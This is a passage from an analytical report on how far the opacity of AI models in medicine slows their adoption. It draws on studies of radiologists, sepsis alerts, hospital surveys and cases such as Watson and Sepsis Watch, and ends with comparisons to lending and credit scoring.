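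These unexplained disagreements unsettled the doctors. One breast radiologist could not see why the AI had marked some calcium deposits and not others, saying "they all look identical to me". The radiologists had nobody to ask for an explanation, as they would when disagreeing with a colleague.

In the lung cancer department, radiologists looked for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, among hundreds of similar white spots on a CT scan. When the AI circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. These checks didn't show why the AI had circled the spot, but they usually let the radiologists decide whether they agreed. One radiologist accepted two unexpected marks and rejected a third. When the AI was down, another set a patient's scan aside and repeatedly asked a technician for the result, then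 reluctantly finished without it.

The breast radiologists each read scans for more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. They typically glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. One called the AI "just another step for me to do". After years of checking unhelpful marks, most of them were convinced that the AI added nothing. False alarms and lack of time may therefore explain their reaction as much as opacity does.

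The third department estimated the age of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which the radiologists could not relate to a method that works in whole years. When they disagreed with it, they could only recheck the same X-ray and book, and they rarely changed their minds. The AI's developers could have supplied a heat map showing which bones mattered most, but the hospital had not installed one.

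Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that doctors in the breast and bone age departments either ignored the AI or accepted it blindly, but nearly all the cases they describe in detail show doctors ignoring it. The evidence that opacity leads doctors to ignore AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads them to accept it blindly.

The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether doctors used the results depended on how much the AI could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. They think explanations would make it easier for doctors to work with AI results but would not guarantee that doctors make the effort.

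The last of these factors also helps reconcile their findings with the TREWS interviews. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient, much as a lung radiologist can recheck the scan. If people can check an output, they have less need to know how the AI reached it. Opacity should therefore matter most for predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as a warning of sepsis before the patient has any symptoms.

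After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS avoided this problem by making the system wait for a sign of organ failure before sending an alert. This presumably meant losing some of its early warning. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared. The suggestions, both possible with a black box, were evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis.

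### False alarms, timing, workload and recipients

Clinicians who receive too many alerts stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert on time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A hospital can develop this problem without changing its software. Jercich reports in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* that Epic's sepsis model sent 43% more alerts a day across 24 hospitals after their first COVID-19 cases than before. The alerts became much more of a nuisance, although the model was no more opaque than it had been three weeks earlier.

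Late alerts are also a nuisance. When Ostermayer and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at two Houston emergency departments, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. A doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis has good reason to close the alert without reading it.

Workload probably matters, but its effect varies. During evening and night shifts, clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis. Radiologists using the clot detector rejected slightly fewer alerts at night than by day (15% versus 19%), but the difference could be due to chance.

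Responses to alerts also depend on who receives them. In one hospital covered by Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in the emergency department but only 57% on the general wards. With TREWS, emergency staff were about 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert on time, after adjustment for other factors. People who had recently used the system were also about 22% more likely to respond. Some hospitals instead send alerts to a dedicated team, such as the rapid response nurses who received them on their phones at four of the Yale hospitals. This can ensure that somebody responds, but Henry, Adams and colleagues point out that the approach is hard to extend to many conditions.

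Information added to an alert helps only if clinicians read it. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a randomised trial in which nurses could open a short lesson from within a sepsis alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lesson got only 30 views. The lesson was about sepsis, not how the alert worked, but an explanation of the model in the same place might well have had few readers too.

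Some clinicians complain about opacity. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health workers' views, lists lack of transparency and high complexity among their reasons for distrusting electronic warning systems. Their other reasons include frequent false alarms, alert fatigue and doubts about whether the systems can identify the sickest patients. The review does not measure how much each complaint affects what staff do.

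Opacity can also make overriding harder. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that doctors override about half of rule-based warnings, because they can weigh the advice against what else they know about the patient. A neural network's output usually comes without reasons to weigh. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, described being unsure whether a flagged abnormality was real and wondering, "am I missing something". A doctor who gives the AI the benefit of the doubt will accept more of its output than one who can see that its reasoning is bad.

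### Why the rates cannot be subtracted

| Tool | Type | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug warnings in Seoul | Rules | Doctor completes the order without the suggested change | 64% |
| TREWS | Machine learning | Clinician records that the patient does not have sepsis | 62% of evaluated alerts |
| Clot detector, first year | Neural network | Radiologist reports no clot | 30% |
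| Clot detector, second year | Neural network | Radiologist reports no clot | 12% |

This table can't show how opacity affects acceptance, because the rates measure different actions. Accepting a drug warning means changing an order the doctor has just written, while accepting a flagged clot often means writing the diagnosis the radiologist would have made anyway. A reader would conclude from one pair of rows that opacity makes no difference and from another that it makes doctors accept far more advice.

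The tools also differ in how often they are right. An override rate combines the rejection of false alerts with the rejection of correct ones:

override rate = share of alerts that are false × share of false alerts rejected + share that are correct × share of correct alerts rejected

Suppose doctors trust two tools equally, rejecting 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the correct ones from each. If 20% of the first tool's alerts are correct, its override rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. If 90% of the second tool's alerts are correct, its override rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%. The 56-point gap comes entirely from how often each tool's alerts are correct, not from opacity.

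The hospital where Henry, Kornfield and colleagues held their interviews offers a fairer comparison, because many of the same staff had used a transparent tool and then an opaque one, TREWS, for the same job. The earlier tool was a sepsis alert that fired when a patient met at least two items on the SIRS checklist and showed a sign of organ failure, a rule the staff could work through by hand. The researchers had no records of the old alerts, so they could not compare override rates or accuracy. But every clinician they interviewed preferred TREWS, even though none of them fully understood it. They remembered the old alert as often wrong and repetitive, and one doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting repeat orders for the same blood test. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis.

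## Which models hospitals adopt, withhold and abandon

Clinicians can override a tool only after their hospital has installed it. Opacity might matter more before that, when the hospital is deciding whether to adopt the tool. If so, we would expect hospitals to adopt the most opaque models last, and at least some to give opacity as their reason for rejecting a model.

### Generative AI overtook predictive AI in 2025

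The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology every year. The share of US hospitals with predictive AI integrated with their electronic records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. For 2025, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals. They found that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, so the newer technology had overtaken the older one for the first time. (The paper's text also gives 66% for predictive AI, but its tables show that this is the share of hospitals using both kinds.)

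The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated with patient records nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61%. Richwine and colleagues report that use more than doubled, but they compare the 77%, a broader measure, with the 2024 rate for integrated generative AI alone. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) is the source of that 2024 rate. Integrated use grew more than hospitals had planned, since another 25% said in 2024 that they would add generative AI within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. According to Richwine and colleagues, generative AI also spread faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government was paying hospitals large incentives to adopt them.

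If hospitals avoided what they cannot understand, we would expect the opposite order. Language models are far more opaque than most risk scores, and hospitals have had decades to get used to risk scores.

A defender of the theory can answer that hospitals might accept opaque AI for paperwork while keeping it away from serious decisions. The growth came largely from ambient documentation software, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Mistakes in a draft usually do little harm, and a doctor who was in the room can correct them without knowing how the software works.

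| Use | Type | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | Generative | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients, such as sepsis | Predictive | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | Predictive | 55% |
| Suggesting billing codes | Generative | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | Generative | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | Predictive | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | Generative | 34% |
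| Answering patients through a chatbot | Generative | 32% |

Hospitals seem to prefer generative AI for office work. But more than half use AI to help interpret images, where mistakes can be serious and the leading tools are neural networks. The survey can't show how heavily hospitals rely on these tools, because it counts a hospital as a user even if only one department has one.

The 2024 survey also allows a rough comparison within predictive AI, because it asked separately about machine learning and older statistical models such as APACHE IV, a score for intensive care patients. Everson and colleagues found that 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models integrated with their records and 55% had the older kind. The two categories don't correspond neatly to opaque and interpretable models, and the comparison doesn't control for accuracy. Still, if hospitals were strongly averse to opaque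 models, the gap should have been bigger.

About 16% of hospitals had only the older kind of model in their records. Of these hospitals, 65% planned to add a language model within a year, even though they were the group most likely to be avoiding black boxes on principle. A few large hospital chains may account for much of the 65%, because one head office can decide for dozens of hospitals.

### Predictive AI probably did not decline

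The share of surveyed hospitals with predictive AI integrated with their records fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Changes in the survey could explain much of this drop, so fewer hospitals may have given up predictive AI than the figures suggest.

The 2024 question covered any predictive model that displayed its output in the patient record or in an app opened from it. The 2025 survey had separate questions for integrated and non-integrated AI, so a hospital whose sepsis score runs in a linked app may have moved from one category to the other. The 71% figure for 2024 excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 analysis counts them as non-users. Everson and colleagues report a more comparable 2024 figure of 68.5%.

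The answers about particular uses, however, suggest an increase. In 2024, about 92% of hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks, or roughly 65% of all hospitals. In 2025, 70% of all hospitals did. That is slightly more than the 69% that said they used any predictive AI, so some respondents evidently do not count a risk score as AI.

### Hospital systems and record vendors

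Richwine and colleagues also estimated how much each characteristic changed a hospital's chance of using AI in 2025, holding the others constant. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a multi-hospital system | +24 | +16 |
| Uses Epic's records | +21 | +20 |
| Large rather than small | +14 | +9 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | +11 |
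| Small rural "critical access" hospital | −8 | −3 (could be chance) |

Hospital systems employ more statisticians and lawyers, so some of their lead may come from being better able to test a model they cannot read, which would fit the opacity argument. The effect of Epic's records is harder to explain this way, because the estimate already accounts for a hospital's size, wealth and membership of a system. Epic's customers can often get a model from a vendor they already have, inside software their staff already use, but this doesn't make the model any easier to understand. Hospitals that used AI from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses than other adopters, out of a possible 16.

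The 2024 survey provides some evidence that testing slows adoption. Everson and colleagues asked whether hospitals tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after installation. The table shows how far each group had progressed in adopting generative AI.

| Checks on predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
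|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that checked models most thoroughly were slower to start using them than those that ran a single check, but they were no more likely to forgo them altogether. Everson and colleagues suggest that some of these hospitals wanted better evidence first. Their caution seems to have delayed them by about a year. Hospitals that did no checking were the most likely to have no plans to use models in the near future, which suggests that a lack of resources holds hospitals back more than high standards do.

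### Hospitals that kept a failing sepsis model

Wong, Currey and colleagues report a rare count from Epic of how many customers use each version of a model. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. More than 100 organisations were still running version 1, four years after the Michigan study showed its poor accuracy and nearly three years after Epic released version 2.

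Michigan's own hospital was still using version 1 for live alerts more than three years after its researchers had published their criticism. It switched to version 2 immediately before its data in the new study begin, on 11 November 2024. The three other health systems in the study had already switched, between August 2023 and August 2024.

Epic's count does not include hospitals' reasons for staying with version 1. Some may have preferred it because it is simpler, but there are more ordinary explanations. Epic recommends retraining version 2 on local patients, which takes work. Hospitals also come to depend on their alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because the hospitals needed a working model to care for patients.

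Inertia like this delays the adoption of good models and keeps bad ones in use, so a model's continued use is weak evidence that the hospital trusts it or that it works.

### The pneumonia network that researchers withheld

The best-known case of people rejecting a model because of its opacity dates from the 1990s, when American researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project, described it with several colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The neural network was the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers considered it too risky for real patients and chose the regression.

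They were worried by the false rule described earlier, which made asthmatic patients appear to be at low risk. They had found it in a list of readable rules that another method had learned from the same data, and they assumed the neural network had learned it too. They could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other false rules it contained.

This reasoning is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unforeseen conditions, and here it was the deciding reason for rejecting the network. Doing so meant giving up a good deal of accuracy. However, the network's developers made that decision, not a hospital that had been offered a finished product.

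An institution that insisted on an interpretable model would have given up a lot of accuracy in 1995 but very little twenty years later, at least for data like pneumonia records. In the same 2015 paper, Caruana and his colleagues tested a newer kind of interpretable model on pneumonia data and found it about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It showed the effect of asthma on a graph, where a doctor could see the mistake and remove it.

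### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital made the opposite choice. In November 2018, it introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, a deep-learning model that estimates every hour how likely each adult patient is to develop sepsis. After a pilot that ended in June 2019, Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of all three of its hospitals, according to Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*. Valan, Prakash and colleagues call it the first deep-learning model in routine clinical care in the United States in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) described it as having "long operated" at the main hospital.

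The developers knew that nobody could understand how the model reached its scores. Elish's *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), an anthropologist's account of the project, describes the model as "totally uninterpretable". The team wrote a one-page fact sheet warning clinicians that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives the team's reasons for not making explanation a priority. Doctors treat sepsis in a standard way whatever caused it, so knowing why the model flagged a patient would rarely change the treatment. Experts also disagree about which patients have sepsis, and medicine doesn't fully understand how it develops. Elish contrasts sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. The right treatment for cardiogenic shock depends on the cause, so a warning without an explanation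 would be much less useful.

The team set out to prove that the model worked rather than to explain it. They compared it with other methods on Duke's own patients, and it consistently detected more cases early. They ran it silently for three months before launch, registered a clinical trial with target improvements, and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. An outside board monitored safety. In the fact sheet, modelled partly on drug labels, they told clinicians to stop using the model if its performance deteriorated. London recommended much the same approach when he compared AI with aspirin and lithium.

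Opacity did create extra work. The researchers told Elish that because the model was uninterpretable, they had to be "even more rigorous" in testing it, which supports the claim that black boxes take longer to validate. The project took about two and a half years to launch. The team spent the first year mainly assembling people and data, the second developing and validating the model and its software, and the last six months on integration. So even if opacity had doubled validation time, it would have added less than a year.

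The delays people complained about came from technical integration rather than opacity. Epic's record software could not run a model that needed so much computing power, so Duke had to build its own connections to live patient data. The team spent six months in weekly calls with Epic and the hospital's technology department, then had to pass load tests and security reviews. The model's complexity contributed to the delays because it increased the computing required, and a transparent model of the same size would have had the same problem.

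Opacity also created work for the nurses. A rapid response nurse watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The doctors never saw the screen and asked questions, so the nurses, on their own initiative, began reading the patient's record before calling so that they could present the full clinical picture. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output does not, and that connecting the output to the decision takes considerable work. A tool that listed the reasons for its scores might have saved some of that work.

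Duke had also tried a transparent tool, an alert based on the National Early Warning Score. This public points score later did better than Epic's deterioration tool at Yale, but at Duke the alert failed to improve patients' outcomes. For some high-risk patients it appeared more than 100 times a day. Elish reports that nurses dismissed 63% of the alerts, while Sendak and colleagues say staff cancelled 86%, though both cite the same research.

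So the same hospital had a poor experience with a simple score and has kept a neural network for years. The two are hard to compare fairly, because the older alert covered deterioration in general and interrupted staff directly, whereas Sepsis Watch had a dedicated nurse to filter its warnings. Most of the evidence also comes from the people who built Sepsis Watch, and Duke licensed the model to a company in 2019. Still, its long use shows that a hospital can rely on an uninterpretable model for an emergency condition if somebody tests it well and organises the work around it.

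Duke built its model for its own use, which probably made it easier to trust because the doctors who proposed the project already knew their colleagues. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied another deep-learning model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at UC San Diego.

### IBM's Watson in cancer care

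IBM's Watson is one of the best-known failures in medical AI. IBM trained Watson for Oncology with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it as a system that would recommend cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas separately tried to build its own adviser using Watson.

MD Anderson spent about $62 million on an AI adviser, then put the project on hold without ever using it to treat patients. In 2016, auditors for the University of Texas System criticised the project's contracts and payments and noted that the adviser did not work with the hospital's new record system. They expressly gave no opinion on the science, so their report cannot show whether doctors would have trusted the finished product.

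Hospitals that tried Watson for Oncology itself had different complaints. STAT reported in 2017 that a Danish hospital had dropped it after finding that its doctors agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, part of the problem was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented patients rather than real records.

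Watson's reasoning was hard to follow, which may have made disagreements harder to resolve. But its recommendations came with published research to support them, and poor advice would have been reason enough to drop it even if every step had been visible.

### An insurer's contested prediction tool

Sometimes the people who object to a model are not the ones who choose it. nH Predict is a proprietary tool from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023 STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction.

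Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that about nine in ten appeals by patients succeeded. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

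The patients could not see how the tool had reached its estimate, largely because its owner kept its method secret. The insurer used the tool anyway, because it did not have to persuade the patients first. If opacity slowed anything, it did so afterwards, through appeals, bad publicity and a lawsuit. Even then, the main complaint was that patients lost care they needed, which a published formula could also have caused.

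### Slow contracts in the NHS

In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest scans and X-rays to 66 hospital trusts that had agreed to adopt it. A 2025 evaluation by Angus Ramsay and colleagues at University College London found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been ready, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients.

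The researchers found that clinical staff were too busy to engage with the project and that the software was hard to fit into old and varied computer systems. Staff choosing between products struggled with large amounts of technical information. Some staff were sceptical about AI or did not understand it well.

Scepticism is the reason for delay most closely related to opacity, but the evaluation does not show that it arose because people could not see inside the models. Better training might have reduced the scepticism. The other problems would have arisen with any new software that had to connect to every hospital's imaging system. Delays may be longer elsewhere, since this was one narrow use of AI and the government was paying for it.

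### How often people blame opacity

Nobody seems to have published the rate at which hospitals abandon predictive models. The American surveys record which kinds of AI a hospital uses now, so a hospital that replaces one model with another looks the same as one that changed nothing. The survey questions used for the adoption figures also don't cover why non-users don't use AI.

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2025 survey by Eric Poon and colleagues, drew responses from 43 American health systems. Of these, 77% named immature tools as a barrier, 47% financial concerns and 40% uncertainty about regulation. "Immature tools" could include some worries about opacity, but it more naturally describes products that do not yet work well.

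*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* re-examines 12 published cases and attributes the gap to seven decisions that hospitals make, or fail to make, before installing a model. These include where the tool fits into the working day, who has the right to decide, and who answers for mistakes. The list does not explicitly include how well staff understand the model. However, the preprint is written to defend a position, and its cases are not a random sample.

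The cases in this section are not a random sample either. They are well known because something went unusually well or badly.

| Case | What happened | Main reasons given | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia neural network | Developers withheld it | Fear of unknown false rules | Decisive |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Some hospitals replaced it, many kept it | Poor accuracy (for replacing it) | None stated |
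| Sepsis Watch | Duke kept it | Early detection, local testing, staff involvement | Extra testing and explaining |
| Watson project at MD Anderson | Put on hold | Auditors criticised contracts, payments and integration | None stated |
| Watson for Oncology in Denmark | Hospital dropped it | Disagreement with local doctors | Possibly made disagreements harder to resolve |
| nH Predict | Insurer used it, families sued | Alleged wrongful denial of care | Secrecy made it harder to contest |
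| NHS chest imaging | Late start | Contracts, old computer systems, workload | Possibly part of staff scepticism |

Opacity was the decisive reason in only one of the seven cases, and that case is about thirty years old. Cost, contracts, integration and poor results come up more often. The stated reasons may be incomplete, because an administrator who is uneasy about an opaque model may find it easier to write that the budget was too small.

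Refusals also get less publicity than failures. A purchasing committee that turns down an unexplained model at its first meeting has little reason to publish the decision, while a $62 million project attracts auditors and reporters. The published cases therefore probably understate how often opacity stops a purchase. The American Hospital Association could measure this by asking hospitals which models they rejected or switched off in the past year, and why.

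## How much delay opacity explains, in hospitals and in other fields

Nobody has measured how long opacity delays AI in hospitals, so the estimate below is this report's own calculation, which combines evidence from different sources with some assumptions. It is too rough to give an exact delay, but it can show how strong the effect would have to be to slow AI by decades.

### Adoption, acceptance and retention

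A tool affects patients only if a hospital installs it, staff act on its output and the hospital keeps it. Its influence is therefore roughly the product of three rates:

influence = adoption × acceptance × retention

Adoption is the share of hospitals that install the tool, acceptance is the share of its findings that staff act on, and retention is the share of those hospitals that still run it some years later. If half of hospitals install a tool, staff act on 80% of its findings, and 90% of those hospitals still run it some years later, its influence is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36% of the maximum.

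To isolate the effect of opacity, one divides each rate for an opaque tool by the same rate for an equally accurate transparent tool, then multiplies the three ratios. A result of 1 means that opacity makes no difference, and 0.5 means that it halves the tool's influence. Losses compound, so a 10% loss at each of the three stages leaves about 73% of that influence.

### The clot detector as a worked example

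The best evidence is on how often radiologists accept an AI's findings. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that an AI detector flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. If distrust of a black box caused the whole difference, radiologists would have rejected only 12% from a transparent detector from the start. In that case, opacity lowered acceptance by 18 percentage points for about a year.

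Acceptance that year was 70% rather than 88%, so the detector lost about a fifth of its influence. Over a year, that equals the loss from switching on a transparent detector about two and a half months late. The 18-point drop applied only to the 10.7% of scans that the AI flagged, so it affected fewer than 2 in every 100 scans.

The answer changes if opacity also caused some of the 12% of rejections that persisted. The table gives the loss over the first five years.

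| Rejections blamed on opacity | Points lost in first year | Points lost in each later year | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| First-year excess only | 18 | 0 | 2.5 months |
| First-year excess and lasting mistakes | 20 | 2 | 3.6 months |
| All | 30 | 12 | 9.4 months |

The row for lasting mistakes relies on data from another hospital group. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, which used Aidoc's clot-detection software. When the software flagged a clot and the radiologist did not, reviewers agreed with the radiologist 85.6% of the time. If the same was true of the lasting rejections, only about 1.7 of the 12 points would be mistakes. The rest would be false alarms, and rejecting those loses nothing useful, even if the radiologist did so because the software is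 opaque.

The 9.4 months in the last row is unrealistic because it would require radiologists to accept every finding from a transparent detector, including the false ones. Zero months is quite possible because the improved interface and growing familiarity with the tool could explain the whole drop in rejections.

The most sceptical radiologists don't quite fit that explanation. In the first months, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of flagged clots. That rate fell to 30% by the second year but rose to about 50% by the fifth, while the median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero. A minority may keep objecting to black boxes, but chance could also produce the rebound, since many radiologists see only a few flagged clots a year.

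Rejection rates also varied for reasons unrelated to the detector's opacity. Male radiologists rejected 18.0% of flagged clots and female radiologists 11.6%, although they all used the same detector. This gap is about a third as large as the first-year excess.

### The combined estimate

The 2024 hospital survey comes closest to comparing the adoption of opaque and transparent models. In it, 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models and 55% had older statistical ones, a ratio of 0.95, although these two categories only loosely match opaque and transparent models.

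For retention, the middle case uses a ratio of 1, because no hospital in the cases described earlier dropped an accurate tool for being opaque. Evidence from other fields also suggests that accuracy matters more than transparency. According to Wang and colleagues, organisations shut down many decision-making systems after researchers or journalists revealed how the systems really performed.

The pessimistic case uses deliberately unfavourable guesses. It assumes that the tool loses a fifth of its buyers and a tenth of its long-term users because of opacity, and that opacity causes all of the lasting rejections.

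| Case | Adoption | Acceptance | Retention | Influence relative to a transparent tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, first year | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Middle, later years | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Pessimistic, later years | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

A shortfall in influence can be converted into a delay if the influence of such tools is growing at a steady rate. If it doubles every *T* years and opacity multiplies it by *R*, the delay is the time that growth needs to make up the difference:

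delay = *T* × log₂(1/*R*)

If influence doubles every three years, the lasting delay is about four months in the middle case and two years in the pessimistic one. That doubling time is cautious, since hospitals' integrated use of generative AI nearly doubled in one year. Testing and regulatory review before launch add to this delay. Duke's experience with Sepsis Watch suggests that opacity adds less than a year of testing, and the slowest FDA reviews take a year or two. The total delay is a little over a year in the middle case and about four years in the pessimistic one.

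For opacity to cause a 20-year delay at the same growth rate, *R* would have to be about 0.01, meaning that opacity would have to remove 99% of a tool's influence. The hospital evidence shows no reduction near that size.

The estimated delay depends on the growth rate. If influence took ten years to double, the pessimistic ratio of 0.63 would mean a delay of nearly seven years rather than two. But some other obstacle would have to be slowing growth that much, and opacity would only add to its effect. The formula also no longer applies once growth levels off, because a hospital that permanently refuses black boxes never catches up.

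### Biases in the estimate

Models that hospitals or developers rejected for being opaque are mostly missing from the record, so the estimate is too low. If hospitals installed four opaque tools for every one they rejected solely for its opacity, the adoption ratio would be 0.8, as in the pessimistic case.

But most of the missing models probably failed for other reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) mention mistrust as one reason so few medical AI systems reach patients, but also tools that take too much time, disrupt established routines, answer the wrong question or need information that isn't available yet. Research on interpretability has not closed the gap between the laboratory and the clinic. They also note that researchers rarely test AI in real clinical settings, so the reasons particular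 models go unused are poorly documented.

Opaque and transparent tools also do different jobs. Many of the opaque tools in hospitals read images, and a doctor can judge the result by looking at the same image. Sokol and colleagues note that the successes are mostly in self-contained visual tasks. Doctors in visual specialities make errors in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with about 15% in many other areas of medicine. An opaque tool for a vaguer problem might meet more resistance than the clot detector did, so the estimate is probably too low for such tools.

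Estimates of how much delay opacity explains are too low if buyers put up with opaque tools because they were more accurate. They are too high if analysts blame opacity when a tool failed because it was inaccurate. They are also too high if analysts count ordinary unfamiliarity with a new tool as distrust of black boxes, and the 18-point calculation may well include this error.

The clot detector also gave radiologists a partial explanation throughout the study, by showing a heat map over the suspicious region. They might have rejected more findings from a detector that gave only a yes or no. This bias makes the estimate too low, but perhaps not by much, since agreement with the AI was no higher among the radiologists who moved the cursor over the image most often than among those who did so least often.

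Finally, the formula assumes that a person acts on the output, so it doesn't cover whether a hospital would let an opaque tool act alone, where opacity ought to matter more. More of these biases hide an effect of opacity than exaggerate it, so the truth for hospitals is probably between the middle and pessimistic cases.

### Predictions about individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence from outside medicine is a collection of roughly 50 uses of prediction that they and their colleagues assembled. Simple regression is common among them, while even random forests, a method from around 2001 that combines many decision trees, are rare. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason.

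If so, institutions in these fields avoid complex models far more than hospitals do. But this delays AI's influence only if a complex model would have done the job better, and often it would not. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of being arrested again, has access to 137 facts about each person. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a linear model with two inputs is nearly as accurate, and that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice do about as well. They also report that across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand perform about as well as machine learning.

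A court that insists on a simple formula therefore gives up very little. But courts have not always done so. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company behind it keeps its method secret. The court required a written warning about the tool's limits and said the score could not determine the sentence.

Wang and colleagues report that FICO, the company behind the most common American credit scores, found complex models only slightly more accurate than regression and chose regression because it was easier to interpret. A survey of the methods companies use would count this as a complete rejection of opaque models, but FICO gave up only a little accuracy. Its choice suggests that interpretability matters most when models are almost equally accurate, though it doesn't show what FICO would have done if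 the complex models had been much better.

### Lending laws that require reasons

American lenders have a stronger incentive than hospitals to avoid black boxes. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, applied this duty to AI in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The circular states that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying the technology is too opaque to understand.

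A lender only has to name the main factors that counted against the applicant, and "need not describe how or why" a factor did so. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender using a neural network could identify the main factors with a post hoc method. But the circular warns that such methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

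The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's online library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The act and the regulation behind the circular remain in force. The bureau changed the regulation in April 2026, but the changes described in its *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

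So the law is less of an obstacle than Amodei's mortgage example suggests. It gives lenders a reason to prefer simple models, but it allows a complex one if the lender can identify the factors that mattered to the decision. Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, operates under the same law and says it fully automates more than 75% of its loan decisions, as Wang and colleagues note.

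### Credit scoring and fraud detection at the same banks

European banks offer a better comparison, because they use AI for two jobs that require different amounts of explanation. A bank may have to explain to a customer why it turned them down. When it suspects card payment fraud, it mainly needs to act quickly, and an investigator can follow up afterward.

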